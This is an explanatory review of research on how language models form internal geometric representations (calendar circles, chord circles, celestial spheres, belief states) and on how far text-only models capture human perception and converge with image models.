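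They then compared their predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The curves for months and years match well in their plots. The patterns for 48 American states, which they predicted from geographical distance alone, match more roughly. There are also mismatches. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve of Wikipedia's word embeddings, because so many articles discuss those years. For the states, the strongest pattern in Gemma reflects whether the tokenizer splits a state's name in two, as with "West Virginia". Word embeddings also misplace "May", which is also a verb, while Gemma puts it on the circle if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The theory gives each word one fixed vector, so it can't account for that last result. Its success with a transformer is therefore an empirical finding that the proofs don't guarantee.

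### Months that never meet

The months still fall on a circle in the right order when the embeddings are computed without data on how often two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues removed this data to test the simplest explanation of the circle, which is that people write "January and February" more often than "January and June". Their abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment they report, they instead set every matrix entry between two months to 0, as if months were unrelated to one another, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. They did not retrain a language model.

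The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August", so each month has a pattern of seasonal words that occur with it, and neighbouring months have similar patterns. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

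Compression helps preserve the yearly pattern. Embeddings with room for every detail of the matrix could largely reproduce the zeros, but embeddings with limited room keep the strongest patterns. The yearly pattern grows stronger relative to the 144 altered entries as the number of seasonal words increases.

Even if a developer deletes every sentence that states a relation from a training text, hundreds of other words may still carry traces of it. We therefore can't conclude that a model lacks the corresponding structure just because its training text has no such sentences.

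### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to any symmetry that forms a group, meaning a set of moves that one can combine and undo. The calendar is a simple case, where the moves are shifts by some number of months. The symmetry determines which patterns can be eigenvectors, and the text determines how strong each one is.

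They first repeated the calendar test on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average cosine between a month's predicted and actual positions was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Before comparing them, they rotated the prediction for the best fit, which by itself produces some agreement. With the month labels shuffled, the average was 0.35.

The second test used the chords in 371 Bach chorales. The 24 major and minor triads are related by transposition, which shifts a chord up or down, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. If neither operation changed Bach's chord statistics, 19 numbers would determine the whole co-occurrence matrix, compared with 300 without these symmetries. Those 19 numbers account for 82% of the variation in the actual matrix, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

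The theory then predicts that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another in the same plane. In the strongest pattern, going up a semitone turns a chord through 150 degrees. Going up a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it through 1,050 degrees, 30 short of three full turns. So C is next to G and G is next to D, as in the circle of fifths. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings is 0.98. Symmetry alone would also allow a circle with C next to C sharp, but the way Bach used chords makes the circle of fifths the strongest pattern.

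The third test concerns large language models. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models 188 names of stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky, in prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from the leading principal components to positions on the celestial sphere and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. The map worked to a significant degree in six of the seven models. The best results had a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, about the radius of a constellation or somewhat more. They also asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

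Storan and colleagues think the statistics of a text can predict the structures a model forms inside. If the co-occurrence of two objects in the sky depends only on the angle between them, the embedding should consist of spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The three simplest harmonics give an ordinary sphere. The theory also predicts a group of five that vary faster across the sky, then a group of seven that vary faster still, which nobody had looked for in these models. In Mistral Large 2, the group of three dominates principal components 1 to 4 (along with a direction that separates stars from constellations), the group of five dominates components 5 to 8, and the group of seven comes after that. Five of the seven models show this order. The cosine is 0.92 for the group of three, against 0.12 for shuffled objects, and 0.73 for the group of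 five, against 0.17.

Finding these extra components is impressive, but Storan and colleagues based the prediction on similarities between the models' activations, which they used as a stand-in for the statistics of the training text. They tested whether the activations look as they would if the text had the right symmetry.

They looked for the symmetry itself in 24 general astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence already correlated significantly with angles in the sky. In those four, the objects fell on the sphere with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled ones. Choosing books this way must favour the theory somewhat, although they note that such a correlation doesn't guarantee a sphere. They estimate that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a sphere as sharp as Mistral's, and think it very plausible that Mistral was trained on that much.

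In the 17 million words of Wikipedia, by contrast, the correlation with the sky was 0.01, because names such as "Cancer" and "Phoenix" usually refer to something else. Someone predicting from that text would have expected no sphere. The prompt also matters, since the sphere faded from the leading components when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked about an object's temperature or mythology. Predicting a structure therefore requires knowing which part of the training text shapes it and which prompts bring it out, and there is no general method for finding either for a large language model.

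### Beliefs about a hidden process

Counts of word pairs ignore order, but much of what a reader works out from a text depends on it. A second line of theory starts from the process that produces the text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move at random between hidden states and print a symbol at each move.

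One of their examples prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts again. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is and has to infer it. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the digits so far. (The term comes from statistics and implies nothing about conviction.) After each new symbol x, the rule for updating it is

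new belief in state j = Σ_i (old belief in i) × p(print x and move to j | i) / p(x)

An observer who has seen "01" knows that these are the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so the random digit comes next and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the observer has seen "10", either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, with equal probability. The next digit is the fixed 0 in the first case and the fixed 1 in the second, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. The two belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it, which is certainly 0 after "01" and has a three in four chance of being 1 after "10".

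Someone who kept only the next-digit prediction would therefore predict the next digit well but the one after it badly. This is why Shai and colleagues expect a model to keep more information than it needs to predict the next token. The argument applies most strictly to networks that must carry everything forward in a single state. The researchers accept that the implication is less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens.

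With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one process, Mess3, the points an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 strings and fitted a linear map from its 64-number activation vectors to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal, even for inputs not used in the fitting, and it became sharper during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which input before fitting, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle.

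A second process prints two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A model that kept only that prediction would merge those states. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers found this geometry in the combined activations of all layers, but not in any single layer.

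The task does not force this arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves the XOR process perfectly but does not represent belief states linearly. The theory therefore identifies only which distinctions a good predictor should keep. Experiments were needed to show that ordinary training also stores them in a form a linear probe can read.

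### From toy strings to real models

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. English has no known list of hidden states, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs about them. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got around this by adding a known hidden variable to text. He had Gemma 2 2B write about 100 million tokens of ordinary-looking text while he pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. He arranged the directions in a ring and switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

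A linear map from the model's activations recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of only 0.49. It picked the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which knew everything about the process. Most of the R² did not require learning the ring, since a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41.

The eight states at first seemed to form a clear ring inside the model. Jerpelea noticed that this could be an artefact, because just after a switch the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When he used only the text before the first switch, the ring vanished from the two leading components, though a fainter one remained. A circle with the states in the correct order accounted for 38% of the differences between them. None of the other 2,519 possible orders accounted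 for as much, but an average order would account for 2/7, or about 29%. The statistics of the hidden process therefore affected the arrangement, but only weakly, and other features of the text had more influence.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing open models without training them further. Each model read strings of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q …") drawn from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs, with R² at the best layer between 0.83 and 0.99.

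These high values are less remarkable than they look, because strings in which each letter depended only on the previous one, or on no other letter, also gave surprisingly high values for most families of processes. The better evidence is that the true process usually gave even higher values, by a margin that varied between processes roughly as the theory predicts.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten letters with a different one, and the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implies. Injecting a random belief had no such effect. This shows that the models use something in that part of their activations. But every belief includes a prediction for the next token, and that prediction alone could explain the effect. It remains open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

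This version of the forward inference starts from the statistics of the prompt, which an observer can choose, so it doesn't require knowing what the model was trained on. It has so far worked only for selected processes with low randomness, and some of the effects were weak or absent in the smallest of the six models.

### Adding months without the circle

Both theories predict how a model arranges its representations, but not how it calculates with them. If months lie on a circle, a model asked for the month six months after August could start at August and move halfway round. Small transformers trained only on this kind of clock arithmetic use periodic representations, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe language models as solving such questions by rotation.

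Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model. The model does have the circle at the word "August". But at the end of the prompt, where the model works out its answer, layer 18 adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. They couldn't reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25.

The evidence comes from causal interventions. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied from a month question into an addition, Llama never answered with a month, and it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. A model that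 simply rotated around a circle of twelve months could not have distinguished these sums, because they fall on the same point.

Llama does the adding with 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, and uses the same units for weekdays, hours and plain sums. These units also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Counts of how often months occur together give no reason to expect a period of 10. They do predict the circle of months, but they would be the same whether a model rotates around it, adds, or has memorised the answers.

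For the sky, too, the arrangement inside a model can be a poor guide to what the model can do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the faintest sphere, but when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for the objects' coordinates, it placed over 70% of them within one degree. That is far more precise than any of the spheres they decoded. No one knows what, if anything, the models use the spheres for.

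## How much do text-trained models capture of what people see, hear and feel?

Most sighted people agree that red is closer to orange than to green, and Western listeners find two notes an octave apart more alike than two notes eleven semitones apart. Psychologists can measure this agreement without knowing what red looks like to anyone, and researchers can check whether a model trained only on text gives the same answers.

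### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, ran an early test on BERT and two similar models. For human perception they used CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They placed 18 English colour words in this space by averaging the colours that people had called by each name, and turned the distance d between two words into a similarity:

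similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

Colours 10 units apart then have a similarity of 0.90, and colours 50 units apart have a similarity of 0.08. Beyond 50 units, extra distance barely changes the similarity, much as people find both blue and green unlike red.

The researchers put every colour word into the same simple sentences and averaged the models' activations for each word. They then checked whether the two spaces rank similarities alike, for example whether violet is closer to purple than to olive in both. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if all such comparisons agree and 0 if agreement is at chance. BERT's best layer reached 0.24, which means roughly 62% of comparisons agreed.

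On this measure, language models capture colour space only slightly better than co-occurrence statistics do, although the paper concludes that they do markedly better. Counts of the words found within three words of a colour term scored 0.17, and BERT's average layer scored 0.19. FastText, which gives each word a single vector as word2vec does, scored 0.23. Far simpler methods could therefore capture much of what these models had learned about colour.

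Abdou and colleagues used a large sample of web text to investigate why some colour words matched human perception better than others. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, while words that describe many different nouns matched better. How often a word appeared in plain statements such as "The banana is yellow" made no significant difference.

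Later studies, including one by Patel and Pavlick (2022), added to this evidence. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues cite them in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* for the claim that text-trained models can name the colours of common objects and reconstruct which colours people find similar.

### Tones, tastes and instruments

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, skipped the activations and asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for similarity ratings. Each prompt explained the task, gave three examples with real human ratings, and ended with a new pair. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with human data. The correlations they highlight are:

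| What people compared | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness of tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Tastes | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

GPT-4 did about as well on consonants as one could expect, even though the figure looks low. When the researchers split their human participants into two halves, the halves' responses correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch.

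The high correlation for colours is less impressive because the models received colours as hex codes such as #FF0000, whose digits give the amounts of red, green and blue light. A program could partly match human ratings by comparing these digits. Names such as "bassoon" contain no such numbers, and the correlations for instruments and tastes are lower.

For pitch, comparing numbers is not enough. Musicians measure pitch in semitones, and a tone of frequency f has the pitch

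p = 69 + 12 × log₂(f / 440)

Doubling the frequency raises the pitch by 12 semitones, or one octave. The models' similarity ratings jumped at exactly 12 semitones, as people's do. If the models had only compared the sizes of two numbers, their ratings would have fallen steadily as the tones moved apart.

Marjieh and colleagues collected the human data on pitch and consonants themselves, and they state that these data were not in the models' training text. The models therefore couldn't have copied the ratings, but they could have drawn on written descriptions of the sounds. Introductions to music explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic ratios when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings.

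They also asked models and people to name 330 colours. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 used *siniy* as its main name for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It was given the same hex codes in both languages, so it had learned something about how each language divides up colours. It was less accurate about where the boundaries fall. In English, it used "turquoise" as its main name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

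### Everyday sounds

Language models do worse on tests of less bookish knowledge about sound. *AudioBERT* (Ok, Yoo and Lee, 2024) found that language models severely lack auditory knowledge, and improved BERT by supplying it with information from audio. *AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used a broader set of questions about pitch, loudness and which things make which sounds. It reports that language models still often lack what hearing people know without effort.

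*How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) examined whether the knowledge of sound that models gain from text is useful for hearing. The researchers gave text-only models written questions, then gave them descriptions of recordings written by another program, and finally adapted the models to take in sound directly. Models that did better on the text tests also tended to do better with real audio, so the text tests measured something that carries over to hearing.

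The models consistently struggled with phonological tasks, which concern the sounds of speech. English spelling is a poor guide to those sounds. For example, "tough" and "though" look alike but don't rhyme. GPT-4 may have succeeded with consonants because phonetics textbooks describe where in the mouth speakers form them, and its explanations referred to those positions. Text-trained models seem to know most about the sounds that people have described systematically in writing.

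### Four thousand words

Knowing what a flower is involves several senses at once, as well as an idea of how to pick one and some pleasant associations. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, therefore compared models with people on about 4,442 words. They took the human ratings from two published collections that cover 18 dimensions:

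- Seven do not ask about a particular sense or body part. They include valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting it is) and imageability (how easy it is to imagine).
- Six are sensory, and ask how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body.
- Five are motor, and ask how much people experience it through actions of the feet, hands, mouth, head or torso.

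Four models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. All four correlated above 0.5 with people on most of the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions, but significantly less on the sensory and motor ones. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives these figures for the two GPT models:

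| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the non-sensorimotor dimensions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and motor dimensions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People don't fully agree with one another either, so the published paper also tested whether a model agrees with a person as well as another person does. On four of the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions, it found no evidence that GPT-3.5 did worse, and the same was true of PaLM on two of the seven. On all eleven sensory and motor dimensions, both text-only models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

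The paper describes a decline in agreement from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features, but the size of each step depends on the models. In one analysis, Xu and colleagues combined the dimensions in each group and compared which words lie close together. For the GPT models, agreement fell slightly from the non-sensorimotor to the sensory group, and nearly all of the drop was between the sensory and motor groups. For the Google models, agreement fell from the non-sensorimotor to the sensory group but no further for the motor group. The researchers suggest that people may write less about movements than about sensations, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

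Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely associated with sight in human ratings. This association accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. But the newer models probably differed from the older ones in many ways besides images. Marjieh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4. In their tests, its advantage over the older models was about as large for pitch (0.16), which a model can't learn from pictures, as for colours (0.15), so they credit better training on text. Hauptman and colleagues treat the version of GPT-4 they tested as trained exclusively on text. Researchers therefore disagree about both what commercial models were trained on and what that training contributed.

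In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) propose extending the comparison to models that specialise in other senses, such as hearing or smell. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a great deal, a text-only model's failure on a rating task may be due more to the model or the task than to the limits of text.

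### People who have never seen colour

People blind from birth know a lot about colour, although John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand it. He suggested that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" was the name of a texture. Hauptman and colleagues point out that people can't perceive colour through hearing or touch, so language must be an important source of what blind people know about it.

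In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested how blind people learn what animals look like. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

Blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than mainly remembering what sighted people had told them. For example, they judged that bats have a texture like mammals but a shape like birds. This works for shape and skin, which tend to go together with kind, but it fails for colour, because crows and swans are both birds but differ in colour. If blind participants had mainly relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on whatever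 is easiest to describe, which Kim and colleagues measured by how consistently sighted people used the same few words for their piles. Colour was by far the easiest to describe and shape the hardest, but blind participants did better on shape than on colour.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), which Hauptman and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern for other objects. Only about half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, which they would have to be told. But blind and sighted people agreed that two stop signs are more likely to have the same colour than two cars, which follows from what stop signs are for. Blind people also share some associations with sighted people that seem to have no practical use. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that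 people who became blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

These results show that people can learn a lot about colour without seeing it. They don't show that a learner with no senses could do the same, because blind people can relate words to what they hear, touch and do. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* asked blind and sighted people to express concepts through silent gestures. Blind participants produced fewer gestures than sighted participants for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as many for things they could pick up and use. A language model has no such experience, but it has far more text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

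### Copied answers or inferred structure

A text-only model might match people's answers because it inferred a structure from many different uses of words. It might also have read the answers, either as published ratings or as sentences such as "strawberries are red".

The ratings that Xu and colleagues used were published before they tested their models, so the models could have been trained on them. GPT-3.5 probably did not simply reproduce them, because its correlations were low both for sight and for feet and legs, which are rated in the same collection. High scores from newer models are harder to interpret. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of these human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of other words, although it gave the models no sensory or bodily experience. Developers could unintentionally produce the same improvement by including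 such ratings in the training text.

Changing the task can make copied ratings useless. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties that come to mind for an abstract word. People often list bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The study found a large and consistent gap between people's lists and those of 21 models, including frontier ones. But it also found activation patterns related to the senses, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. So a model can contain information about these things without using it as people do when it generates its own answers.

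Researchers can also ask questions that nobody has asked before. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects are likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours serves the purpose of one object but not the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers.

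Blind participants' answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and GPT-4's correlated at 0.50 with both blind and sighted participants. GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from having more, by about the same margin as people did. It can't have copied these ratings, and its training text is unlikely to have stated the number of colours for all 60 objects.

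The differences within pairs are harder to explain. Their correlation was 0.51 between blind and sighted people, 0.60 between GPT-4 and blind people, and only 0.23 between GPT-4 and sighted people. The paper infers that GPT-4 and blind people learn from language in partly different ways. With just 30 pairs, some of this pattern may be due to chance. The paper also leaves open whether GPT-4 reasons about what colours are for or relies on its enormous memory.

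Models seem to rely on memory more than blind people do. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, both arbitrary facts that a learner without sight has to read somewhere. Smaller models sometimes give green for a banana, which Hauptman and colleagues attribute to people mentioning colours more often when they are unusual. But statements of fact can't be the whole explanation, because they gave colour words no advantage in the study by Abdou and colleagues. A reasonable guess is that models learn how colours relate to one another from many kinds of sentence, and the colours of particular things mostly from people who mention them.

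A direct test would be to remove the sentences that state the colours of certain objects, train a new model on the remaining text, and ask it what colour those objects are. The experiment by Karkada and colleagues on month names that never appear together came close, but it used word embeddings rather than a full language model.

### Preparing to see by reading code

Researchers have changed the training text of full language models to find out where their visual abilities come from. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports over 100 controlled experiments with models of five sizes and many mixtures of text. The researchers trained models on text, then connected them to image input and trained them further on images. A visual prior is the knowledge or skill that a model gains from text before it receives any pictures and that helps it once it does.

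The study found two separable priors, one for perceiving what is in a picture and one for reasoning about it. They came from different kinds of text and grew differently with scale. The reasoning prior came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, which contain few descriptions of what things look like, so it is unlikely to come from copied descriptions. It may also not be specific to vision, since a model that has learned to reason about programs could apply the same skill to a diagram. The researchers tested the models' vision after training them on images, so the results show how well text prepares a model to see, rather than what a model trained only on text knows about how things look.

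In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) studied language models trained only on text. They added an instruction to "see" or to "hear" to the prompt and compared the models' representations with those of vision and audio encoders, which turn images or sounds into vectors. They measured whether the same items were near or far from each other in both sets of representations. Telling a model to see moved its representations closer to those of the vision encoders, and telling it to hear moved them closer to those of the audio encoders.

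The models received no image or sound, so the instruction must have brought out structure they learned from text. A test with a neutral prompt may therefore underestimate how much sensory information a text-only model carries. Only a causal intervention could show whether the model also uses this structure to answer questions about sights and sounds.

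## Do models trained on text and models trained on images represent the world alike?

A photograph of a harbour and a written description of it both record the same place. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks grow and train on more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind such records, so it matters less and less whether they learn from text or images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, which here correspond to text and images.

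If this is true, the forward inference becomes much easier, because someone who wants to know how a large text-only model represents the world could look at an image model instead.

### Why text and images might lead to the same place

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. A larger network is more likely to find the best of them. Training also favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks, so two large networks are unlikely to learn different complicated ones. In line with this, they found that among 78 image models, those that did well on more tests were more similar to one another.

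To link images with text, they add a mathematical argument about an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and every event has exactly one picture and one caption. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Its best solution is to give observations a and b vectors whose dot product is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

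where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. This is much the same comparison with chance that predicted the circle of months. If a ferry and a lighthouse occur together four times as often as chance would have it, the dot product of their pictures is log 4, or 1.39. Each picture has exactly one caption, so the two captions also occur together four times as often as chance, and a network trained on captions arrives at 1.39 as well. The two networks never see each other's data, yet all their similarities match.

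The argument fails without a one-to-one match between captions and pictures. A caption that leaves out the ferry's colour fits many pictures, and Huh and colleagues doubt that a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs limits how similar the models can become, but leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

### Counting shared neighbours

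The vectors of an image model and a text model have different lengths and unrelated axes, so nobody can compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods instead. They give pictures to the image model and the matching captions to the text model, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in both sets of vectors. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

score = average over all items of (neighbours in common / k)

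Suppose there are five items and k is 2:

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| gull | aeroplane, sparrow | sparrow, lighthouse | 1 |
| sparrow | gull, aeroplane | gull, aeroplane | 2 |
| aeroplane | gull, sparrow | ferry, gull | 1 |
| ferry | lighthouse, gull | aeroplane, lighthouse | 1 |
| lighthouse | ferry, aeroplane | ferry, gull | 1 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. Neighbours picked at random would give k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average, so this score is only slightly above chance.

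The test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher against image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that at most 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues don't say whether this is strong similarity plus noise or weak similarity with a lot left to explain.

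### Bigger models and lucky matches

Larger models can score higher on many similarity measures even when their representations have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two causes. The first is width, the number of values d in each vector. When n items are compared, many standard measures give unrelated vectors a score that grows with d/n. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs to choose from. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 80 layers each have 6,400.

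Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and to repeat the whole analysis many times. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, the repetition has to include the search for the best pair of layers, or the result would still favour deep models. If τ is the score that only about one shuffle in 20 exceeds, the calibrated score is

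(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.30 with τ at 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the similarity of 204 pairs of language and image models. The tendency for more capable language models to be more similar to image models mostly disappeared on measures that compare all the distances between items at once. On one of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between ability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

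The shuffling also partly answers a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported similarity may come from spurious correlations, which become easier to find as models grow. Shuffled captions would produce accidental correlations too, so these don't seem to explain the neighbour score. But shuffling can't show whether the real similarity comes from the world or from the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions.

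### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with far more items to choose from, using OpenLlama, a language model, and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. With ten neighbours per item, the score fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. At the lower score, the models share about one neighbour for every twelve items. This is still thousands of times more than chance, but two identical models would score 1 whatever the number of items.

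More items make the test stricter because they supply closer neighbours. In the example with five items, a gull's nearest neighbours include a sparrow because it is the only other bird. If we add millions of pictures and captions, the gull's neighbours in the image model may be other white birds with their wings spread against a blue sky, while its neighbours in the text model are other captions about gulls, including gulls on the ground stealing chips. Both sets are closer matches than the sparrow, but they may share no items. Koepke and colleagues found that the average similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour, where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.80 to 0.91 when they went from 1,024 items to a million.

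A stricter test alone would lower the score for any two models that aren't identical, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the same millions of items. (One of these pairs was two sizes of OpenLlama, which sets a rather high standard.) The score for text and images also stayed stable as the number of items grew when the researchers set k to 1% of the items. The original test used about the same share (ten of 1,024). What Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is therefore agreement about fairly broad groups, such as birds or ships.

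Koepke and colleagues then tested whether the captions were too short. They had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer descriptions made the text and image models' representations more similar, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. The rank correlation between the two models' distances was then still only 51–58% of what two image models reach with each other.

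The researchers describe the result as shared coarse structure with different fine structure, but some of their numbers don't fit this description neatly. When they averaged the pictures in each category, the correlation between the distances was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 they found for the least similar pair of image models. When they compared only pictures within the same category, the correlation was similarly 77–85% of that between image models. Much of the disagreement must therefore concern individual pictures from different categories, such as whether a given gull is closer to a given ferry or lighthouse.

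### Better captions

Koepke and colleagues also reported that language models had stopped becoming more similar to image models as they became more capable. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent language models were no more similar to image models than the trend among weaker predecessors predicted, and usually less. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the captions caused this result. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The correlation between similarity and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed descriptions written by people.

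The correlation was still 0.59 after another model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason. Herbst and colleagues think captions have to be clean and describe what is in the picture. This is plausible, although with 21 models some of the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could be chance. The kind of ability matters too. Similarity to DINOv3 correlated at 0.73 with scores on a school science test, but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems, so a model can apparently get better at arithmetic without becoming more like an image model.

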